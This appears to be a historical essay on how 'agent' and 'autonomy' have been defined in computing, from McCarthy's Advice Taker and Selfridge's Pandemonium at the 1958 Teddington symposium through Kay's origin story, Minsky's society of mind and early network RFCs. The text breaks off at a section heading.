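# Agents as delegates: definitions since 1958 and the changing meaning of autonomy

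## What "agent" and "autonomy" can mean

In computing, an agent is a program or machine that acts. Many writers add that it acts for a person, who hands over a task and sets limits on how it may be done. Others count anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them as an agent, whether or not it acts for someone. Both groups usually call agents "autonomous", but they mean several different things by that word. Histories of the idea often begin with two papers given at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. By 2026, "agent" commonly refers to a system in which a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses one action after another and carries them out through other software.

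### The word and its two senses

English took "agent" from Latin *agens*, the present participle of *agere*, to drive, do or perform. According to Merriam-Webster, the word in Medieval Latin already covered both a thing that produces an effect and a person with authority to act for another. The entry *Agent* in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) separates three meanings: one who has the power to act, one who acts for another "by authority from him", and an active cause such as heat or a chemical. The American Heritage Dictionary (2022) still includes both insurance agents and infectious agents. A travel agent books a hotel at a customer's request, whereas a whitening agent such as bleach produces its effect without acting on anyone's behalf.

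In the *delegate sense*, an agent acts for another party, within authority that party has given. In the *actor sense*, an agent is anything that senses and acts, whether or not it acts for anyone. This is a little narrower than the sense used in chemistry, which includes substances such as bleach that act without sensing. Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) depicts the actor sense as a loop in which the agent receives percepts from its environment through sensors and acts on that environment through effectors.

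A travel agent fits both senses. A fox that sees a rabbit and chases it fits only the actor sense, because it represents nobody. A simulated fox in an ecologist's model also fits only the actor sense. The ecologist wrote it and learns from it, but it has no authority to act in the ecologist's place.

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) that "agent" originally meant someone who acts on behalf of someone else, and that artificial intelligence had "all but lost" this sense. Most of his colleagues, he wrote, used the word for an entity that functions continuously and autonomously in an environment where other processes and agents are at work. He made an exception for researchers on intelligent interfaces, who spoke of software agents carrying out a user's wishes. Shoham is a more reliable source on his colleagues' usage than on which sense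 came first, since Merriam-Webster dates the first known English use to the 15th century, in the sense of one that acts or exerts power.

The delegate sense survived in software. Croft (1997), in *Intelligent Software Agents*, starts from the dictionary definition of an agent as a person "authorized to act for another" and gives the agent discretion to make decisions and commit resources for a client. *What is an agent?*, part of Hyacinth Nwana's survey of software agents, puts the chance of consensus on a definition at nil, partly because researchers do not own the word as they own "fuzzy logic", since the public already used it in terms such as "travel agent".

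### Principal, mandate and retained authority

The delegate sense needs three more terms, which a house sale can illustrate. Suppose an owner hires an estate agent to find a buyer, and wants at least £400,000, a sale by the end of June and no viewings on Sundays. The owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom a delegate acts. (The term is old; in a dictionary entry that Wordnik reproduces, the agent acts for another, "called his principal".) The *mandate* is what the owner has asked for, together with the limits on how the agent may do it.

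The mandate lets the agent pick the photographs, write the advertisement and decide whom to show round first. An offer of £395,000 falls outside the mandate, so the agent must take it to the owner. An offer of £402,000 in April meets every term but is harder to handle, because the agent may expect a better one next week and may suspect that the owner would rather wait. No owner can foresee every case, and a delegate who meets an unforeseen one must either guess what the principal would want or ask.

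*Retained authority* is the principal's continuing power to override, revoke or stop. The owner can raise the price, turn a buyer away or dismiss the agent. In practice this power has a time limit, because dismissing the agent does not undo a sale once the owner has signed a binding contract with the buyer. This kind of control is also part of the legal definition of an agent, who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control in dealings with third parties.

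### Four meanings of autonomy

Autonomy literally means self-law, which seems to be much more than most engineers have in mind. The weakest sense is *unattended operation*, in which a system runs without human intervention. Shoham found that his colleagues meant something close to this, that an agent's activities do not need constant human guidance. Unattended operation alone requires very little of a system. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* gives the example of lifts, which once had human operators and now work without them. The Academy classes lifts as automatic systems, on a spectrum that runs from user-controlled through automated to autonomous.

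Another kind of autonomy is *discretion over means*, which is choosing how to reach a goal that someone else has set. A taxi driver has it when the passenger names the destination and the driver picks the route. *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter by Michael Wooldridge, describes a software example in which a person gives a program a query whose answer is spread across several Internet sources, and the program searches them and combines what it finds. The person does not choose where the program looks first.

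Designers of learning systems often use "autonomy" in a third sense, *independence from built-in knowledge*, meaning that the system's behaviour depends more on its own experience than on what its designer put in. Course slides from Bryn Mawr College, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, give almost the same definition, under which a system is not autonomous if its designer's prior decisions guide it. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and is not always desirable. The slides add that an agent needs some built-in knowledge as well as the ability to learn, because without it the agent may not survive long enough to gain any experience.

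Lastly, autonomy can mean having *own goals*, that is, pursuing goals that no principal has set. This meaning underlies the popular fear of machines. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, describes the dystopian picture of a superintelligence whose "self-generated goals and interests" diverge from those of humankind, and separates it from the arguably more pressing concern about a different class of autonomous systems. Writers do not always make clear which meaning they intend. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", which leaves open whether a designer wrote the agenda.

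A device can be autonomous in one of these senses but not in others. A plain thermostat switches the heating on half a degree below the setting and off half a degree above, and it may run for ten years without anybody touching it. It is about as autonomous as a device can be in the sense of operating unattended. But it has no discretion over means, because the manufacturer fixed the one thing it can do. It also learns nothing, and the householder chooses the temperature. A newer model might record when the householder gets up and warm the house beforehand. It would then depend less on its built-in knowledge, but the householder would still set the temperature.

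A traveller might ask the travel booker for a trip that reaches Lisbon by noon on Monday for under £300. The program compares airlines, airports and connections, and picks an itinerary that no person had thought of, so it has wide discretion over means. But if its makers have it wait for the traveller's agreement before paying, it has less unattended operation than the thermostat. If they wrote all its search rules in advance, it also has no more independence from built-in knowledge than the thermostat. It has no goals of its own, even if it favours airlines that pay its makers a commission, though in that case it acts for a second principal whom the traveller cannot see.

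It follows that "more autonomous" has no clear meaning until somebody says in which respect.

### Five questions for any definition

A reader can see most of these differences by asking five questions about each definition: who sets the goal, who chooses the means, who starts the action, who can stop it, and who answers for the result. The list is a modern reading aid, not taken from a historical source. A definition that leaves one of the questions open may still suit its writer's purpose.

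| | Estate agent | Plain thermostat | Travel-booking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The owner | The householder, with the dial | The traveller |
| Who chooses the means? | The agent, within the mandate | The manufacturer, in advance | The program, within the limits on price and time |
| Who starts the action? | The owner, by hiring the agent | A fall in temperature | The traveller, with a request |
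| Who can stop it? | The owner, until a contract binds | The householder | The traveller, until the payment goes through |
| Who answers for the result? | The agent to the owner, the owner to the buyer | The householder, installer or manufacturer | The traveller or the company behind the program |

Starting an action and choosing the means are independent. The thermostat starts by itself but chooses nothing, while the travel booker waits for a request and then chooses a great deal. Independence from built-in knowledge, which has no row of its own, affects the choice of means, because a system that learns from experience takes over choices that its designer would otherwise have made beforehand. The last row differs from the other four because a program can fill any of those, but a person or a company must still pay for a wrong ticket.

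### Ascription and description

In his introduction to the collection *Software Agents* (1997), the computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw distinguished two ways of defining an agent. By *ascription*, a system is an agent because an observer chooses to regard it as one. By *description*, it is an agent because it has certain attributes, which anyone can check against a list, as many writers of the 1990s did.

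Shoham's definition is the clearest case of ascription. He defines an agent as an entity whose state people view as made up of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, and concludes that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". Anything can then be an agent. His test case, which he dates to his paper *Time for Action* (1989), is a light switch. One can coherently treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes that we want current. We tell it what we want by flicking it. No observation would refute this description, but Shoham objects that it isn't useful, because we understand the mechanism and have a simpler mechanical account. We lack such an account for robots, people and perhaps operating systems, so mental vocabulary becomes useful for describing them.

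The argument has two acknowledged sources, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and McCarthy (1979). Dennett held that the issue is whether we can coherently view a system as having intentions, not whether it "really" has them. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy argued that such talk about machines is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know of a machine's state. He distinguished whether it is legitimate from whether it is useful. He thought it legitimate to ascribe three beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. But ascribing beliefs is easiest for a machine whose workings we know, such as a thermostat, and most useful for one whose workings we mostly don't know.

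To keep "agent" from becoming a mere label that fits anything, Shoham sets three requirements for calling part of a machine a belief, say. There must be a precise theory of belief that roughly matches common sense, the component must demonstrably obey the theory, and the theory must be useful in analysing or designing the machine. The light switch fails the third requirement. Shoham's example of a useful theory comes from networks of processors. Engineers already reasoned informally that processor B would hold back a message because it knew that A did not yet know the network was up. The formal version says that a processor knows a fact when the fact holds in every possible state of the whole network in which that processor's own local state is the same as now. This definition meets the theory's rules, and it helped researchers prove that protocols work. In principle they could have done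 without the word "knows", but their statements would have been too complex to grasp intuitively.

Three decades later the dispute is still open, though the example is now a thermostat rather than a switch. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Google DeepMind) says that a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts what it does to that goal. It argues that applying any of these tests requires the observer to make a choice that the system itself does not settle. The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether an action starts inside a system depends on which causal variables are in the model. The behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock's behaviour fits the goal of rolling downhill. A fixed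 rule linking inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument is weakest where they call these choices "arbitrary". Having to make a choice doesn't make all the options equally good, and they themselves mention predictive or explanatory power as a way to select among them. Shoham's reason for dropping the light switch is similar.

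Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that such a view makes agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They want a test based on a system's internal workings, and they sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and at most rescales its input and adds some noise. A Class II system transforms its input and can hold an internal state, but the rule it follows never changes. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes with the system's own past activity, and they argue that agency is possible only in this class. Because this condition is necessary but not sufficient, the test can rule out agency but cannot establish it. It rules out thermostats, although which class they belong to is less clear. The paper puts the classical on/off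 thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, but "bang-bang" is just another name for an on/off controller. A thermostat that must remember whether the heating is already on does have a small memory, so its class depends on how much detail the description includes.

All of this concerns the actor sense of "agent". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers' conditions for agency are much looser than those that apply to human beings. Whether something is a delegate is a different question. A stranger is a homeowner's estate agent only if the owner has given him the job. An onlooker can't make him one by finding it useful to describe him that way, and studying his brain wouldn't settle the matter. For a program, likewise, the evidence is who gave it which task, with what limits, and who could take the task back.

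## 1958 to 1986: The Advice Taker, Pandemonium and the disputed origin of the term

The National Physical Laboratory held the symposium *Mechanisation of Thought Processes* in Teddington from 24 to 27 November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) described a planned program called the Advice Taker. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959), by Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a system for recognising patterns. Its later date is that of the printed proceedings.

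In 1984, the computer scientist Alan Kay wrote that the idea of an agent originated with McCarthy in the mid-1950s and that Selfridge coined the term a few years later, when they were both at MIT. According to Kay, they had in mind a system that would take a goal, work out the details itself, and ask a person for advice "in human terms" when it got stuck. He described it as a "soft robot" that lived and worked inside the computer.

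That is close to a description of a delegate, and later writers on agents have quoted it as the origin of the idea. Kay was eighteen at the time of the symposium, so his account is not first-hand. Readers can check much of it against the two papers, the printed discussion and a late interview with Selfridge.

### The Advice Taker

The Advice Taker was to solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. Other programs, finished or planned, shared this approach, including Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theory Machine and Gelernter's geometry program. Their designers had built the heuristics (the rules of thumb that guide the search for a proof) into the programs. McCarthy wanted the Advice Taker's heuristics to be sentences too, so that a person could improve its behaviour by telling it something, without knowing much about how it worked.

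McCarthy used checkers to motivate this. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, and it remembered old games so that it could depart from a line of play that had lost. Samuel had anticipated both kinds of change. No program then existing or proposed could discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition" in checkers. McCarthy's ultimate aim was programs that learn from experience as well as people do, but he argued that a program can learn only the kind of thing it could also be told, so he began with programs that could be told things.

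People instructed computers in sequences of imperatives, but they instruct each other mainly in declarative sentences that describe the situation, with a few imperatives to say what they want. McCarthy saw advantages in both methods. A machine carries out a list of imperatives faster, and the writer need not assume that the machine knows anything beforehand. Declarative sentences can draw on previous knowledge and have logical consequences. Their order matters less, so afterthoughts are easier to add, and the person giving the instructions needs to know less about the state of the system.

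The working part of the design is the *immediate deduction routine*, which takes a list of premises and writes down every conclusion that follows from them in one step. McCarthy expected to need only one rule of inference, which would substitute particular things for variables and then apply modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B"). The routine contains no information about the subject. Whatever intelligence the program had would lie in the procedures that choose which premises to give the routine, because running it on everything stored in the program would take too long.

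Some of the conclusions are imperatives, which the program obeys. It might, for example, print a sentence, move sentences from one list to another, or start the deduction again on the altered lists. Because it can restart the deduction, the program runs in a cycle of deducing and obeying. McCarthy defines a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

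The Advice Taker was still only a design in 1958. McCarthy called it a joint project with Marvin Minsky, but said Minsky was not responsible for the views in the paper. He hoped to write another paper on the heuristics before anyone started programming.

### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy illustrated the design with a small problem. He is at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to go to the airport. The obvious solution is to walk to the car and drive. He set out sixteen premises from which a machine could deduce this, and the table below gives them in slightly condensed form. A comma means "and", and an arrow means "if ... then".

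| Premises | In plain words |
|---|---|
| at(I,desk); at(desk,home); at(car,home); at(home,county); at(airport,county) | Where everything is |
| at(x,y), at(y,z) → at(x,z) | Whatever is at a place is also at any larger place around it |
| walkable(home); drivable(county) | One can walk around the home and drive around the county |
| walkable(x), at(y,x), at(z,x), at(I,y) → can(go(y,z,walking)) | Inside a walkable place, I can walk from where I am to another spot |
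| drivable(x), at(y,x), at(z,x), at(car,y), at(I,car) → can(go(y,z,driving)) | Inside a drivable place, if I am at the car, I can drive from where the car is to another spot |
| did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y) | After going somewhere, I am there |
| want(at(I,airport)) | The goal |
| (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x,y,z) | If situation x makes action y possible, and y brings about z, then y leads from x to z |
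| canachult(x,y,z), canachult(z,u,v) → canachult(x,prog(y,u),v) | Two actions can form a plan if one ends where the other begins |
| x, canachult(x,prog(y,z),w), want(w) → do(y) | If x is the case, and "y, then z" leads from x to something wanted, do y |

"Canachult" is presumably short for "can achieve ultimately".

The deduction takes eight steps. Home is walkable, and the desk and the car are both there, so the walking rule gives at(I,desk) → can(go(desk,car,walking)), or "if I am at the desk, I can walk to the car". The county is drivable and contains both home and the airport, and the car is at home, so the driving rule gives "if I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport". The rule about going gives two more steps, that after the walk I am at the car and that after the drive I am at the airport.

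Next the program turns each trip into a canachult statement. Walking leads from at(I,desk) to at(I,car), and driving leads from at(I,car) to at(I,airport). Because the walk ends where the drive begins, the program can join them into one plan for getting from the desk to the airport. The traveller is at the desk and wants to be at the airport, so the action rule applies. It produces the eighth line, do(go(desk,car,walking)), and deducing that line starts the action.

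It orders only the walk. The order to drive would have to come from another cycle, once the traveller is at the car. But the printed action rule applies only to two-part plans, and by then only one part is left. McCarthy noticed that he needed a way to treat a single action as a one-step program, and left the details for later.

He gave more thought to how the program would find the sixteen premises among everything else in its memory. The program files facts under the names of the things they concern. McCarthy observed that 3812 is just a number to most people, but most Americans have something filed under 1776. At the start, the program's main list contains only the goal. The program looks for anything filed under want(at(I,airport)) and finds nothing, since the problem has not come up before. It then tries the more general heading want(at(I,x)), for getting anywhere, which contains the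 rules about walking and driving and an instruction to find out where "I" is. Under want(x), for wanting anything, it finds the rules about plans. It then looks for a place that contains both the starting point and the destination, reaches the driving rule, finds that driving requires being at the car, and repeats the search to find the walking rule.

### The objections at Teddington

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel opened the printed *Discussion of the Paper*. He said that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which I. J. Good had recently proposed founding, and then criticized the paper's example.

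Bar-Hillel's complaint about the word "at" was the easiest to answer. He argued that if "at" means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", the relation cannot be transitive, or everything would be in the neighbourhood of everything else. McCarthy replied that he had meant only the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. The objection would have mattered little anyway, because none of the eight steps depends on the rule Bar-Hillel attacked.

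Bar-Hillel's stronger objection was to the conclusion itself. He asked how "Walk from your desk to your car!" could follow from the premises when a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might decide to cancel the flight. The example also left out time, including when the traveller had to be at the airport. McCarthy answered that he had not been proposing a practical problem, only an example for thinking about kinds of reasoning.

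The action rule causes a problem because it issues an order as soon as some plan leads to something wanted. If someone told the program about taxis, it could deduce an order to call one as well as an order to walk to the car, and the premises would not determine which to follow. In the terms of the house sale, the mandate contains a goal but no limits on how to reach it. The sixteen premises provide no way to state that one plan is better than another, though McCarthy could have replied that a person supplies limits by telling the program more, which was the point of the design.

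Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that serve as premises, a question he called decisive. He did not believe that any program could sort all the facts in the universe by their relevance to an arbitrary problem. In his view, a sound argument even for the airport case would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex, so the gap between McCarthy's programme and its execution was enormous.

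McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he held that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the small example, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity. He also explained his remark about what the machine has in memory. Starting it off with "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" would have been cheating, he said, because a person who knows many places in the county does not carry a separate sentence like that for each journey between them. This is a fair answer to the question of cheating, but it does not explain how the machine would find what is relevant. The only search that McCarthy described succeeds because somebody has filed the right rules under the right headings.

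Selfridge joined in, and his remarks bear on Kay's story, in which Selfridge and McCarthy have the same system in mind. He thought Bar-Hillel was wrong to ask whether the program was logically consistent. What mattered was whether McCarthy could keep making small changes until it worked the way he wanted, and nobody knew that yet. Selfridge also criticised McCarthy, but for the opposite reason. McCarthy took deductive logic for granted, he said, when in fact it is "something to be concocted". When Bar-Hillel protested that this defence was beside the point, Selfridge answered: "I am not defending his programme, I am only defending him." McCarthy, the supposed inventor of the idea, and Selfridge, the supposed inventor of the word, disagree in this exchange, printed at the time, about how to build a thinking program, and neither mentions agents.

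### Whose "I" is it?

In the sentence at(I,desk), "I" is the person at the desk. The program reasons, but the desk, the car and the wish to travel are his. On this reading, the Advice Taker gives advice as well as taking it. Bar-Hillel read the result this way when he translated it as "Walk from your desk to your car!", which a program would print for a person to read. McCarthy's short list of things the program can do also includes printing but not walking.

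The "I" could also be a machine in the traveller's position. McCarthy gave this reading some support when he wrote of a machine with human competence in finding its way around, and of a routine that answers the question "where am I". The logic is the same under either reading, and he did not dwell on the difference.

Neither reading of the airport example involves a delegate. A delegate acts in the principal's place, for example by collecting a parcel from the airport or buying the ticket. An adviser leaves the action to the client, and a robot that wants to be at the airport itself travels for its own purposes.

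The Advice Taker does share one important feature with later delegates, discretion over means. A person adds a sentence beginning with "want", and the program works out the steps. The person also starts the process and can probably interrupt it, because McCarthy planned for "manual intervention" and display devices through which people could communicate with the system. He did not discuss authority or who would answer for a bad plan, and he had little reason to, because his example involved no third party and put no money or property at stake.

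### Pandemonium

Selfridge was working on problems that nobody can specify fully in advance. One of his examples was a typewriter that takes dictation, which many people had tried and failed to build. A designer cannot write down every way a person might pronounce a word. Selfridge proposed a system that would improve itself, made of many parts working in parallel. He argued that handling data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and that an assembly of "quasi-independent modules" is easier to modify than a machine in which every part interacts with every other in complex ways.

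He called the parts demons. In Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, a conversation recorded in May 2006, he confirmed that the name Pandemonium comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Selfridge (1959) arranged the demons in four levels:

- *Data demons*, at the bottom, store the incoming data and pass it on.
- *Computational demons*, or subdemons, each perform some calculation on the data, such as checking for a particular feature.
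- *Cognitive demons* each stand for one possible answer, for example one letter of the alphabet. A cognitive demon weighs the results from below and computes a "shriek", which is louder the better the evidence fits its answer.
- The *decision demon*, at the top, picks the loudest shriek.

In a simpler version, each cognitive demon did all its own calculations. Many of these were the same, so Selfridge moved them down to the subdemons, which served all the cognitive demons. He thought the main advantage of the change was that it made the system easier to improve by learning.

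An invented example shows how learning works. Three subdemons look for an upright stroke, a closed loop and a diagonal leg, and each reports 1 if it finds its feature and 0 if it doesn't. The cognitive demon for R multiplies these reports by weights of 1, 2 and 0 and adds up the results. The demon for P does the same with weights of 1, 3 and 0. A written R has all three features, so the R demon shrieks at 3 and the P demon at 4, and the decision demon wrongly picks P. Raising the R demon's weight for the diagonal leg from 0 to 2 makes it shriek at 5 for the same letter, so the decision demon correctly picks R. A written P has no leg, so it still gives 3 for R and 4 for P, and the decision demon still picks P.

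The weights begin as guesses. The system improves them by hill climbing, which means trying a small change, scoring the system's answers, and keeping the change if the score goes up. This method can get stuck at a set of weights that no small change improves, even though a very different set would do better. Selfridge also wanted the system to discard subdemons that contributed little and to make new ones by altering or combining those that remained.

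McCarthy's Advice Taker would choose its own means to a goal and would improve when a person told it something. Pandemonium only outputs a label, so it chooses no course of action, but it was meant to become independent of built-in knowledge by adjusting its weights to the patterns it met. Later writers used "autonomy" for both the choice of means and the independence from built-in knowledge.

The demons in Pandemonium are parts of one recogniser, not delegates of the decision demon. Although the decision demon is at the top of the hierarchy, it gives the others no task, sets them no limits and cannot dismiss them. It only compares the numbers that reach it. The demons also have no dealings with anyone outside the system. They are like neurons in a person's visual system, which help him to read although he did not appoint them. Later teachers have also presented the demons as parts of a system.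 Boeree introduces Pandemonium as a picture of the mind as a collection of tiny demons, and Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e* points out that its structure resembles that of the primate brain in some important ways.

If anything in Pandemonium acts for a person, it is the whole system, in the weak sense in which any tool does.

### Testing Kay's account

Kay's account makes several claims, which fare differently when set beside the material from Teddington.

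| Kay in 1984 | What McCarthy and Selfridge wrote |
|---|---|
| McCarthy had the idea in the mid-1950s | McCarthy presented the Advice Taker in 1958 and did not call it an agent |
| The system takes a goal and carries out the details | The Advice Taker starts from a "want" sentence and deduces what to do |
| It receives advice in human terms | It takes the kind of statement that one would make to a person, though in a formal language |
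| It asks for advice when it is stuck | When a search fails, it looks under a more general heading; McCarthy mentions no questions to a person |
| It is a soft robot inside the computer's world | The example concerns a desk, a car and an airport |
| Selfridge coined the word | Selfridge called the parts of his system demons, subdemons and modules |

Kay is right about the goal and about taking advice. A program that accepts a statement of what somebody wants and finds the steps by itself was an unusual proposal in 1958, and it can reasonably be seen as an ancestor of later software assistants. But the request for help seems to be Kay's addition, or at least something McCarthy did not put in the paper. It would make the program behave much more like the estate agent who rings the owner about a low offer.

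The origin of the word "agent" is harder to trace. It does not appear in McCarthy's paper or in the printed discussion. In 2006 Selfridge talked to Husbands at length about where Pandemonium came from, including his work on pattern recognition and his friendship with Jerry Lettvin, who was then studying the frog's visual system. He called Pandemonium a powerful idea that people like "but nobody uses". He also said that, as far as he knew, he had been the first to describe visual features specifically enough for a computer to detect them. He did not use the word "agent" in that conversation or claim to have coined it, but this is weak evidence because Husbands did not ask him about it.

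*Oliver G. Selfridge ’45*, a 2008 obituary in The Tech, reports that people credited Selfridge with coining "intelligent agents" for programs that can observe changes in their environment and respond to them. This gives Kay's account only weak support, because the term is different and is used in the actor sense, for programs that act but not on anyone's behalf. The obituary also does not identify who gave Selfridge the credit, so the claim may well go back to Kay himself.

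The Tech also reports a forecast of Selfridge's that comes much closer to the delegate sense. He said machines would eventually analyse an operator's instructions to work out what the person really wanted, which is not always what the person had asked for. The estate agent faces the same problem with the April offer. The obituary does not connect this forecast with the word "agent".

Selfridge may have used "agent" in conversation at MIT before the term appeared in print, and Kay may have heard about it from someone who had been there. Without a document from the time, the claim that Selfridge coined the term rests on a report made a quarter of a century later.

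### Two other starting points

Reagle (1998), in *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse*, says that the first technical use of "agent" in artificial intelligence was apparently in 1959. He cites the Pandemonium paper and a November 1959 report by Beatrice and Sydney Rome of the System Development Corporation on Leviathan, a computer simulation of behavioural systems. In both, he says, the word described the constituents ("agents or demons") of some larger self-organising behaviour.

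Reagle's account gives less independent support than it seems to for Kay's claim that Selfridge was the source of the word. Reagle treats "agents" and "demons" as two names for the same thing and quotes no sentence in which Selfridge writes "agent". His date is that of the Teddington proceedings, so "1958" and "1959" do not conflict as dates for Pandemonium. Most importantly here, his description contradicts Kay's. Kay's agent is a whole system that takes a goal from a person, whereas Reagle's agents are components, and the interesting behaviour belongs to the system they make up. Leviathan also fits Reagle's description, because the constituents of a simulation, like the fox in the ecologist's model, do not represent anyone outside it.

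Reagle adds that "agent" in artificial intelligence did not always refer to programs. In the case grammar that Charles Fillmore published in 1968, the agent is whoever performs the action that a verb describes, so "the boy" is the agent in "the boy opened the door". Researchers who worked on language therefore had a sense of "agent" as an actor from linguistics. Because several ordinary and technical meanings were in use at once, it is doubtful that the word had a single inventor.

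*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) gives a much later date, identifying a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger as the first indexed publication to contain the term. That paper introduced the actor model, in which a computation consists of many separate units, called actors, that send one another messages. An actor that receives a message can send further messages, create new actors, and set how it will handle the next message.

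Hewitt and his co-authors describe an actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". "Actor" is the technical term here, and "agent" is an ordinary English word used to explain it. An actor has little independence, because its cue is an incoming message and its script is code that somebody else has written. It also has no principal, since requests between actors are simply how computation proceeds in the model.

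Bent's date of 1973 for the first indexed use does not refute the 1959 date, because an index is likely to miss conference proceedings and company reports from the 1950s. Bent says artificial intelligence "likely" borrowed the term from neighbouring fields such as physics and biology, where an agent is a cause or an influence. The next example, a 1980 paper by Chytil about systems that work symbiotically with people, seems closer to the delegate sense, though a delegate works for someone rather than with them.

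Neither Reagle nor Bent credits McCarthy with any part in the origin of the term. Nwana's survey, published between Kay's article and their papers, traces software agents to research on systems of many interacting agents rather than to McCarthy.

### From demons to the society of mind

Minsky's well-known book *The Society of Mind* (1986) also treats agents as parts of a larger whole. Minsky describes a mind as many small processes, which he calls agents. Each does something so simple that it needs no intelligence of its own, and the intelligence comes from how they are connected. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, an agent called Builder switches on others that begin the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on agents that find a block, get it and put it in place.

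Minsky had close ties to both men in Kay's story. He was McCarthy's partner on the Advice Taker and gave a paper at Teddington. In his conversation with Husbands, Selfridge recalled meeting Minsky in 1953, employing him at Lincoln Laboratory for a couple of summers, and running an early meeting on artificial intelligence with him in 1955. If the demons of 1958 influenced later work, one would expect to see that influence in Minsky's book. The resemblance is strong, as Selfridge and Minsky both explain intelligent performance by simple parts that are not themselves intelligent.

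Selfridge, however, mentioned the book while talking about purpose, which he thought was what artificial intelligence most lacked, and did not present it as a continuation of Pandemonium. He said that Minsky had discussed some of these issues "in very different terms". Selfridge wanted programs with motives. A system that tries to win as many games as possible was only a beginning, he said, and "you want the software to care". Caring in this sense leans towards autonomy as having one's own goals, although Selfridge compared it to the way parents encourage and motivate their children, so the goals would be shaped partly from outside. He was describing research he still hoped to do at the age of about eighty, not something he had built in 1958.

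Unlike Selfridge's demons, the agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind* assign work. Builder activates other agents, which activate others in turn. Of the work that descends from Pandemonium, the book comes closest to describing delegation. But Builder is itself a process in the child's mind. It doesn't authorize the agent that finds blocks to deal with others on its behalf, and that agent cannot refuse the task. The child who wants a tower hasn't engaged any of these agents and doesn't know they exist.

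### How much of the delegate story dates from 1958

A defender of Kay could reasonably say that people can have an idea before they have a name for it, so the absence of "agent" from McCarthy's paper does not show that the idea was absent. In 1958 McCarthy had already separated the person who states a goal from the program that finds the means, and had worked out the detail down to the individual predicates. It is accurate to call the Advice Taker a forerunner of software delegates in that respect.

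Calling it a definition of a delegate is hindsight. Besides having a goal and a choice of means, a delegate must act for someone, within limits that the person has set and can withdraw. The airport example lacks these elements, whatever one calls the program. Pandemonium lacks them too, and it does not take a goal. McCarthy used "advice" to mean only true sentences that a program could add to its premises, but the word suggests a conversation between a person and an assistant, and an imperative such as do(go(desk,car,walking)) looks like a job being done. A reader who comes to the two papers from Kay's passage can therefore easily read the missing elements into them.

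McCarthy's ideas about reasoning with sentences could have reached later builders of agents by many routes, whether or not the word "agent" came with them. Showing that a *delegate* definition came down from Teddington would require evidence that someone took it from there before 1984, and there is none in Kay's passage. The passage is better evidence of what Kay thought an agent should be in 1984 than of where the definition came from.

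## From 1971: Agents and proxies in network standards and in law

While researchers in artificial intelligence used "agent" for parts of a mind or of a simulation, network engineers used it for ordinary programs that acted for somebody or something else. Reagle describes this as a separate usage, in which an agent is a service that acts on behalf of another. The engineers published their proposals in numbered memos called Requests for Comments (RFCs), first for the ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, and later for the internet.

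### Agents for consoles

According to Reagle, "agent" first appeared in an RFC in February 1971, in a memo about administration, and became a technical term two months later in RFC 129. That memo, *A Request for Comments on Socket Name Structure* (Harslem, Heafner and Meyer, 1971), compares ways of naming sockets, the numbered endpoints through which programs on different computers connect. In its example, two users agree by letter or telephone to connect at a certain time. User A must know which socket to call, and both users must be confident that they have not reached an interloper.

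Three of the schemes in the memo are meant to help the two users find and recognise each other. The fourth assumes that programs connect to programs. Some of these programs, Harslem and colleagues wrote, "are really agents for local consoles", and a console would generally communicate through "some such software agent" rather than directly with the software that ran the computer's network connections. The network therefore needed to identify the program, and people could identify themselves to the program afterwards for purposes such as accounting. A program at the Rand Corporation already worked this way. Its socket names had 24 bits for the program's number, seven to tell its connections apart and one for the direction of the data.

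The phrase "software agent" was in print thirteen years before Kay's article. This shows that engineers could call a program an agent *for* something without expecting it to be clever, though it doesn't settle whether Selfridge used "agent" in conversation in the 1950s. The Rand program is a weak example of a delegate, because it mostly gave terminals a way onto the network and nobody had given it a goal to achieve there.

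### The secretary in the message header

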